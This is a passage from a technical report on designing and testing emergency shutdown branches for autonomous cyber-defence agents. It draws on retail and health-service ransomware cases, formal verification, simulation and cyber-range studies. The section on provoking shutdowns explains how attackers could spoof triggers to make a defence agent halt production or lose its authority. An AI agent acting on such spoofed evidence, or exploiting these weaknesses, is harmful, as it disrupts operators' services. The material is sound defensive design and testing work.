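|---|---|---|
| Time from entry to detection | About an hour | Two days |
| Ransomware | Prevented | Ran on some servers |
| Who stopped services | Staff | Staff, by the company's account |
| Longest major disruption | Food ordering, about two weeks | Online shop, nearly seven weeks |
| Estimated loss of profit | £107 million | £300 million before insurance |

The Co-op figure comes from its results for 2025 (Co-op, 2026), in which the company also reported £285 million in lost revenue and attributed both losses to its own "protective action". M&S's figure is an early forecast. Norman said each week without online sales cost about £10 million in profit, so seven weeks would explain only about £70 million of the £300 million. The rest must have come from elsewhere, including the slow return of M&S's other systems.

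Co-op appears to have saved a lot of money by disconnecting systems before the ransomware ran. The largest disconnection came six days after the first alert, so the quick detection and the smaller restrictions of the first weekend may have mattered just as much.

Two companies are too few to settle the question, and these two differed in other ways. Co-op had divided its network more thoroughly. M&S depended more on the internet, with online sales making up about a third of its fashion, home and beauty business (S&P Global, 2025). Co-op may also have been more alert, since its executives had seen press reports of trouble at M&S. Both companies shut systems down, though Norman thought Co-op had done so more radically, so there is no comparison with a company that stayed connected.

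The figures allow a rough check of Co-op's decision. If the ransomware would have cost Co-op the £300 million that M&S lost, and the cut prevented all of that loss, the cut was worthwhile as long as the ransomware was more than about 36% likely to run. The likelihood was probably higher than that, because hostile software was already contacting systems outside the network. The £300 million is a weak basis for comparison because it includes the cost of M&S's own shutdown and comes from a different kind of business.

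Another comparison comes from Ireland, where the same attackers targeted Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health through the same network. Both noticed suspicious activity before the ransomware ran, and both prevented widespread encryption. The hospital blocked access to its systems, while the department installed a security tool on 13 May. The next day, the department shut down some services and cut off access to its email for six days. It waited a month to reconnect to a set of shared government tools.

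This is good evidence for acting early but weaker evidence for shutting down, because the outcome was mostly due to a block and a security tool. The HSE shut down its systems after the ransomware had started to encrypt them, so it suffered harm from both the attack and the shutdown.

One hospital identified malicious activity on 10 May, another passed alerts to the HSE on 12 May, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed about unhandled threats on 13 May. The HSE investigated none of these warnings. The ransomware ran at 1 am, when the antivirus monitoring service had only an on-call engineer because it was outside its normal hours of 8 am to 6 pm.

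An agent with permission to isolate a single suspicious machine might have helped in those four days. *From Promise to Peril* (2025) argues more generally that security teams with too little automation will miss serious events or respond too slowly, especially against attackers who use AI. The paper does not measure this effect, but the missed Irish warnings are a good example of it.

The Co-op attack shows the limits of Kott's advice that people should not intervene. Software blocked the bad connections it could recognise, and people then made the much larger decision to cut off the zone, apparently with good results. They had six days to prepare. Kott's objection would be stronger against an attacker who needs only minutes, and a crisis meeting held hours after the discovery, as at M&S, would then have been too late.

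### Provoking a shutdown

Co-op lost £107 million in profit without any ransomware running. The intrusion was real and the response was probably right, but the loss shows what an attacker could gain by making a company shut itself down. A saboteur who knows which signs will stop a factory only needs to produce them, which may take less skill and leave less evidence than attacking Op_Server.

An attacker can provoke a shutdown for reasons other than stopping production. The shutdown can distract staff from a theft elsewhere or push a company into weaker emergency procedures, as with the spacecraft safe modes described earlier. If the response includes wiping machines, it can also destroy traces of an earlier intrusion. Repeated false alarms may help a patient attacker most, because after several pointless stoppages the production manager is likely to take away the agent's authority, and the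 attacker can then launch the real attack.

The earlier calculation, in which two independent alarms raised the probability of an unmitigable threat to 0.81, covers only accidental errors. The alarms are no longer independent if an intruder can set off both on purpose. In that calculation, both alarms went off in 98 real emergencies and 22 false ones out of 100,000 episodes. If attackers whom the agent could have handled normally staged about 320 more, or just over 3 per 1,000 episodes, the probability would drop to about 0.22, the point at which a shutdown stops being worthwhile.

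Each trigger should therefore require at least one piece of evidence from a source the intruder cannot influence from its likely position. An attacker with root access on Ent2 controls much of what the agent learns about Ent2, including whether a repair seems to have worked. A traffic record from the network switch is much harder to fake from there. If a single stolen account or compromised machine would be enough to set off a trigger, that trigger needs another source of evidence.

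Someone has to maintain the extra source, and when it breaks, the agent may miss a real emergency. An attacker could also now prevent a shutdown by blocking the switch's record. If the agent loses that source, it should call a person and use its milder measures rather than assume that nothing is wrong.

Any trigger can be fooled, so the owner should also limit how much one decision can stop. Kott's rule that an agent may damage only its own computer is the strictest such limit and would forbid cutting off a subnet. The factory's rules are looser. The agent may cut two links by itself but may never stop the service on Op_Server, so the most an attacker can provoke is some hours without outside orders and data, provided the subnet can run alone. In a company with 50 sites, the agents might be allowed to cut off two sites in total before a person has to approve a third.

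Such a limit would let the agents protect only two sites in a real attack on ten at once. The other eight would depend on how quickly someone answered the phone. An owner who can't accept that could raise the limit for less disruptive measures, such as isolating office machines, and keep it low for anything that stops production.

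## Testing the emergency branch before it is trusted

Limiting what one decision can stop makes a false shutdown less harmful, but the owner still needs to know how often the agent would shut something down wrongly and whether a real shutdown would work. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that the duty to check an agent's performance, reliability and risk before deployment grows as training environments become more like working networks. Nobody has published such checks for an emergency branch, so the order of the tests below is based on design reasoning. It starts with tests that can't disrupt anything and ends with tests that stop real equipment.

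### Checking the tree's logic

A model checker is a program that works through every state a model can reach. It either confirms a property or produces a counterexample, meaning a run in which the property fails. The worked branch needs two properties:

1. Once the evidence of an emergency is on the blackboard, the link closes within N ticks.
2. While the latch is set, no node of the ordinary defence receives a tick.

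The exact wording of the property being checked matters, as one drone controller shows. Ingrand proved that when the battery is critical, the controller's behaviour tree calls the landing action within two ticks. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt the tree as closely as they could in their own checker and found a run in which the battery is critical and the drone doesn't land. In that run, the drone is already flying to its charger because the battery is low. The sequence node above the battery checks has memory, so each tick resumes the flight and skips the checks.

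Ingrand's proof is correct, but its two ticks start only after the tree has measured the battery and found it critical, so it doesn't cover a tree that has stopped measuring. That is why the first property above starts when the evidence reaches the blackboard, not when the guard reads it.

Tracing the worked branch by hand reveals a similar flaw. Suppose the firewall hangs and the switch needs two ticks to turn off its port. The firewall command times out, and the tree starts the switch command. On the next tick, the fallback node starts again from the left and resends the firewall command, which returns Running, so the switch command receives no tick. If that cancels the switch command, the port never turns off. Adding a condition that skips the firewall for a few ticks after it fails fixes this.

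Even then, the worst case takes longer than the five-tick example. The evidence arrives on tick 1, the firewall command starts on tick 2 and times out on tick 4, and the switch finishes on tick 6. By the earlier formula, the trigger would have to fire when the attacker is six steps from disrupting Op_Server instead of four.

BehaVerify has no built-in measure of how long an action takes, so the designer adds a counter that goes up on every tick until the link closes, and checks that the counter never passes N. The tool also assumes that every node returns immediately and that the outside world changes only between ticks. A firewall command that blocks the software for 40 seconds would break the first assumption, so the proof would no longer apply.

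The designer decides how accurate the model's sensors are. If the designer lets the link test give a wrong answer on any tick, the first property fails, because a false "closed" reading stops the branch from sending either command. This counterexample shows that the link test needs a second, independent source. The second property establishes only that the ordinary defence gets no ticks, so a Restore that began earlier may still be running on the server.

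The size of a behaviour tree is a manageable problem for model checking. Ingrand's checker took 76 minutes to list the 49 million states of a drone tree with 38 nodes. BehaVerify, which treats a whole tick as one step, checked one property of a simple tree with 2,055 nodes in about two seconds. The number of variables matters more than the number of nodes, so a model of the factory should represent the attacker only by its distance from Op_Server instead of tracking all 10^39 states of the network.

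BehaVerify can include a small neural network by listing its output for every possible input. For the 52-bit summary in CAGE Challenge 2, that list would need about 4.5 quadrillion entries. It is simpler to let the learned policy in the model choose any action on any tick. If the properties still hold, they hold for every policy, including one that an attacker has taken over, provided the model also limits what a hijacked policy can write to.

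The alternative to testing is a mathematical proof. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (Tadiello and Troubitsyna, 2022) describes behaviour trees in Event-B, a formal language in which the designer states facts that must always hold and proves that every event preserves them. The paper's example is a robot that starts 10 metres from a wall and may move one metre closer only if it is at least 5 metres away. Tadiello and Troubitsyna proved that the robot never comes within 3 metres of the wall.

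The proof assumes that each move takes effect instantly and never fails. A robot that skidded three metres in one move could end up two metres from the wall, and an attacker with a stolen password could similarly advance several steps at once. Event-B suits the second property, that something never happens. But Tadiello and Troubitsyna's version doesn't cover decorators, which the worked branch uses throughout, so someone would have to add them first.

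### Deriving the triggers from hazards

An emergency branch is no use if it responds well but to the wrong trigger. The trigger in the worked branch was based on one attack route, through Ent2. A hazard analysis instead starts from the harm and works back to everything that could cause it. Engineers often draw the result as a fault tree, with the harm at the top and its causes joined below by AND gates, which need all their inputs, and OR gates, which need only one.

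*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) describes software that turns fault trees into behaviour trees. An AND gate becomes a sequence node, an OR gate becomes a fallback node, and each basic event becomes a condition. A layer above pairs every hazard with a safe state, and a further layer selects the pairs that fit the driving situation, such as a one-lane road in heavy traffic. The tree checks the most dangerous situations and hazards first. A fallback node stops at the first success, so it checks the likeliest cause first, while a sequence node stops at the first failure, so it checks the least likely cause first.

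The supervisor was tested on an autonomous Renault Mégane with deliberately introduced faults, one at a time in 47 tests and several together in 33. It identified the right fault 94% of the time on average, usually within 0.15 seconds, and raised a false alarm in 2% of normal cases. In most of its errors, it mistook one fault for another. In one test the car left its planned path, and the emergency brake stopped it just over a second after the supervisor detected the problem.

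The false alarm rate was much worse before tuning. Whenever the navigation software lowered the target speed for a bend, the car briefly exceeded it, because braking takes time. The team had to choose how long an anomaly must last before it raises an alarm. A defence agent faces the same choice when a server stops responding during a restart.

In the factory, a fault tree would have the disruption of Op_Server at the top. The present trigger covers an attacker who holds Ent2 and survives Restore. The tree would also include a stolen administrator password for Op_Server and a supplier's remote connection into the operational subnet. Cutting the link to the enterprise subnet would not block the supplier's connection. A separate tree should have a false shutdown at the top, with undeclared maintenance and failed sensors among its causes.

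The method would need some changes for a network:

- **Probabilities.** Conejo and colleagues measured how often each fault occurs in normal driving. Such rates mean little when an intruder can cause faults at will, so the analysis should rank causes by what an attacker can reach.
- **Several faults at once.** The car's supervisor identifies only the first fault it finds. An attacker could set off a minor alarm to hide a serious one, so the agent should check every hazard on each tick and respond to the worst.
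- **The safe state.** A car can usually brake to a halt. The factory needs a different safe state for each operating situation, which fits the method's layer for driving situations quite well.

### What simulation can and can't show

A simulator can run thousands of episodes overnight, including ones with broken tools and false readings. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that the CAGE Challenge 2 simulator lacks the range of actions that human defenders have, so it needs extra actions before it can be used for this test. A new action for cutting the link should take time, sometimes fail and reduce production, or the test will make the emergency branch look better than it is.

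Simulators can also mishandle emergency commands. In CAGE Challenge 4, a later game in the series, Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any command an agent sends while its previous action is still running. An emergency branch that interrupted a slow Restore to cut a link would therefore appear to act, but the link would stay up. They also found that random choices in the policy of one leading defender, KEEP, produced at least 89% of the variation between episodes. A single episode's score is therefore unreliable, and testers need many repeats.

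*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 25 specialists on why simulated results don't carry over to real networks. Part of the gap comes from the simulated machines, users and attackers, and the rest from how designers turn network defence into a game. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, actions take anything from seconds to minutes or longer, and nobody can reset a working network after 100 steps. The specialists also warn against "magic" observations that no real sensor provides, such as a flag marking a host as compromised.

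Few researchers have measured how well results from a simulator carry over to other environments. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, cite the original report on CybORG, in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded 66% of the time on a matching emulated network. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, found that attack agents' win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2% when they were moved between environments, but did not fall when the environments were closely alike. Neither result concerns shutdowns, but both suggest that a simulated success rate is best treated as an upper estimate.

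### Emulation with real machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment so far on an emulated network. It is relevant because the agents could power off a host or cut it off from other subnets. The network had 37 machines, simulated office workers and an automated attacker that ran for two hours. The researchers penalised the defender for each compromised host and for each host it took out of service.

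The table gives average costs with the office workers active. The direct attacker headed for one payroll server, and the exploring attacker chose targets more randomly.

| Defender | Direct attacker: damage | Direct attacker: cost of defence | Direct attacker: total | Exploring attacker: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
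| Learned agent, trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender reduced the damage from the attack but did more harm than it prevented, because it disabled healthy machines. The attack would have had to be about 3.4 times as damaging for the best agent to be worthwhile. Against the exploring attacker, the same agent did better than doing nothing, so the value of a shutdown depended heavily on the attacker.

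Adding false alerts to the simulator made a large difference and takes little work. People still did far better than any agent, although only five people took part. The penalties also depend on how the scenario's designers rated each host, and those ratings put a high value on keeping machines available.

Nyberg and colleagues list what went wrong while they ran the experiments, and several items could defeat an emergency branch:

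- Some shutdown commands never ran because a message queue was full, but the agents assumed that every command worked.
- The first version of the isolation command also blocked the host's alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening there.
- Simulated users turned machines back on after the agent had turned them off.
- For a while the attack software barely worked, and the defenders got the credit. The team noticed only when a defender that did nothing scored just as well.

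After that last failure, the researchers began each day with a run on an undefended network to confirm that the attacker could succeed. Tests of the emergency branch should begin the same way, because with a broken attacker the results would show no missed emergencies even if the branch didn't work.

Du and Kiekintveld train their defender on eight emulated hosts rather than in a simulator, so isolating a machine drops its users' sessions. After three days of training, the defender lost about half as much as two standard learning methods did. The attackers follow fixed scripts, so the result doesn't show how the defender would cope with one that adapts.

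### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent reads live network data and records what it would do, but its account has no permission to act. This is the best way to estimate the rate of false shutdowns, because the data includes the backups, migrations and odd habits that designers forget to simulate.

Once the agent decides to cut the link, the latch stays set and the agent makes no new decisions, so a reviewer has to release the recorded latch promptly or the test stops producing data. Anything recorded after that first decision is also doubtful, because the real link stayed open. Reviewers should therefore count incidents rather than ticks, and use evidence that the agent didn't supply to judge whether each shutdown decision was justified.

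Shadow mode can't show how long a shutdown takes, because no command runs. It also gives little information about missed emergencies, since a company may go years without a real one. The missing data has to come from staged attacks in the emulated network.

### Live drills

Live drills test the halt and the recovery on real equipment. The first drill can halt only the agent. An operator uses each halt channel in turn, and staff check that the agent's credentials stop working, that queued commands don't run and that the scripted defence starts.

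A later drill cuts off the operational subnet. Staff should break something on purpose, for example by letting the firewall password expire, so that the switch has to make the cut instead of the firewall. If the safe state depends on the subnet running alone for four hours, at least one drill has to last four hours. A five-minute drill would not reveal that Op_Server checks its licence every 30 minutes, or that its clock drifts after two hours.

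The drill continues after the link reopens, until production is back to normal. As with the rollback rehearsals in SecODD, a failed drill should suspend the agent's authority until a new drill succeeds. Drills can cause outages, so the process engineers need the authority to stop one at any point.

### Measures and sample sizes

Four measures cover most of what an owner needs to know:

| Measure | What to count | Main source |
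|---|---|---|
| False shutdowns | Shutdowns per year with no unmitigable threat | Shadow mode |
| Missed emergencies | Share of staged unmitigable attacks that do harm before the safe state | Emulation |
| Time to safe state | From the first available evidence to a verified safe state | Emulation and drills |
| Recovery time | From the safe state to normal service | Drills |

Testers should measure time to safe state from when evidence of the need to shut down first appears, because measuring from the trigger leaves out any delay in triggering. The slowest result matters more than the average, since an attacker needs only one slow shutdown.

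False shutdowns should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose the emergency branch causes none in 1,000 test episodes. If the true rate is p per episode, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.3% per episode. If the agent makes one decision a minute and an episode has 100 decisions, it completes 14.4 episodes a day. A rate of 0.3% would then mean one false shutdown every 23 days on average.

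As a rule of thumb, n episodes without a false shutdown rule out false-shutdown rates above roughly 3/n per episode. A year contains 5,256 episodes, so showing a rate below one false shutdown a year takes 3 × 5,256, or about 15,800, episodes without one, which is three years in shadow mode. A single false shutdown during the test raises the requirement to about 24,900 episodes.

Ten copies of an emulated network could produce 15,800 episodes in under four months, but if they all used the same scripted users, they would all miss the same rare event. Simulated episodes take even fewer resources to produce but have the same weakness. A sensible compromise is to use simulation to find faults and to quote a false shutdown rate only from shadow mode, even if its margin of error is wide. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the test. Strictly, a software update to the agent or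 a new server on the network restarts the count.

Testing for missed emergencies takes relatively few runs, because the tester stages an emergency in every run. If the branch handles 59 staged attacks without a miss, its miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. AISI reported a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, using an AI attacker for all 59 attacks would cost about $10,000.

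All these figures depend on future episodes resembling the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker has an incentive to make them differ. Suppose an odd pattern of logins causes a false shutdown and occurs by chance once in 100,000 episodes. A test of 15,800 episodes would probably miss it, but an intruder who discovers the pattern can use it to cause false shutdowns repeatedly.

CardiffUni's agent, for example, had no disruptions against the B_line and Meander attackers. A tester who saw none in 1,000 episodes would have put the rate of disruption below 0.3%, but an attacker trained against the agent disrupted Op_Server on 66% of steps.

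Testers therefore also need attackers that learn from the branch's responses, with one rewarded for causing a false shutdown and another for reaching Op_Server without triggering a real one. Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other where feasible. Testers should report how long the attackers searched, what they knew about the branch and what they found, because the search doesn't produce a failure rate. An intruder with a month may still succeed even if the test attackers found nothing in a week.
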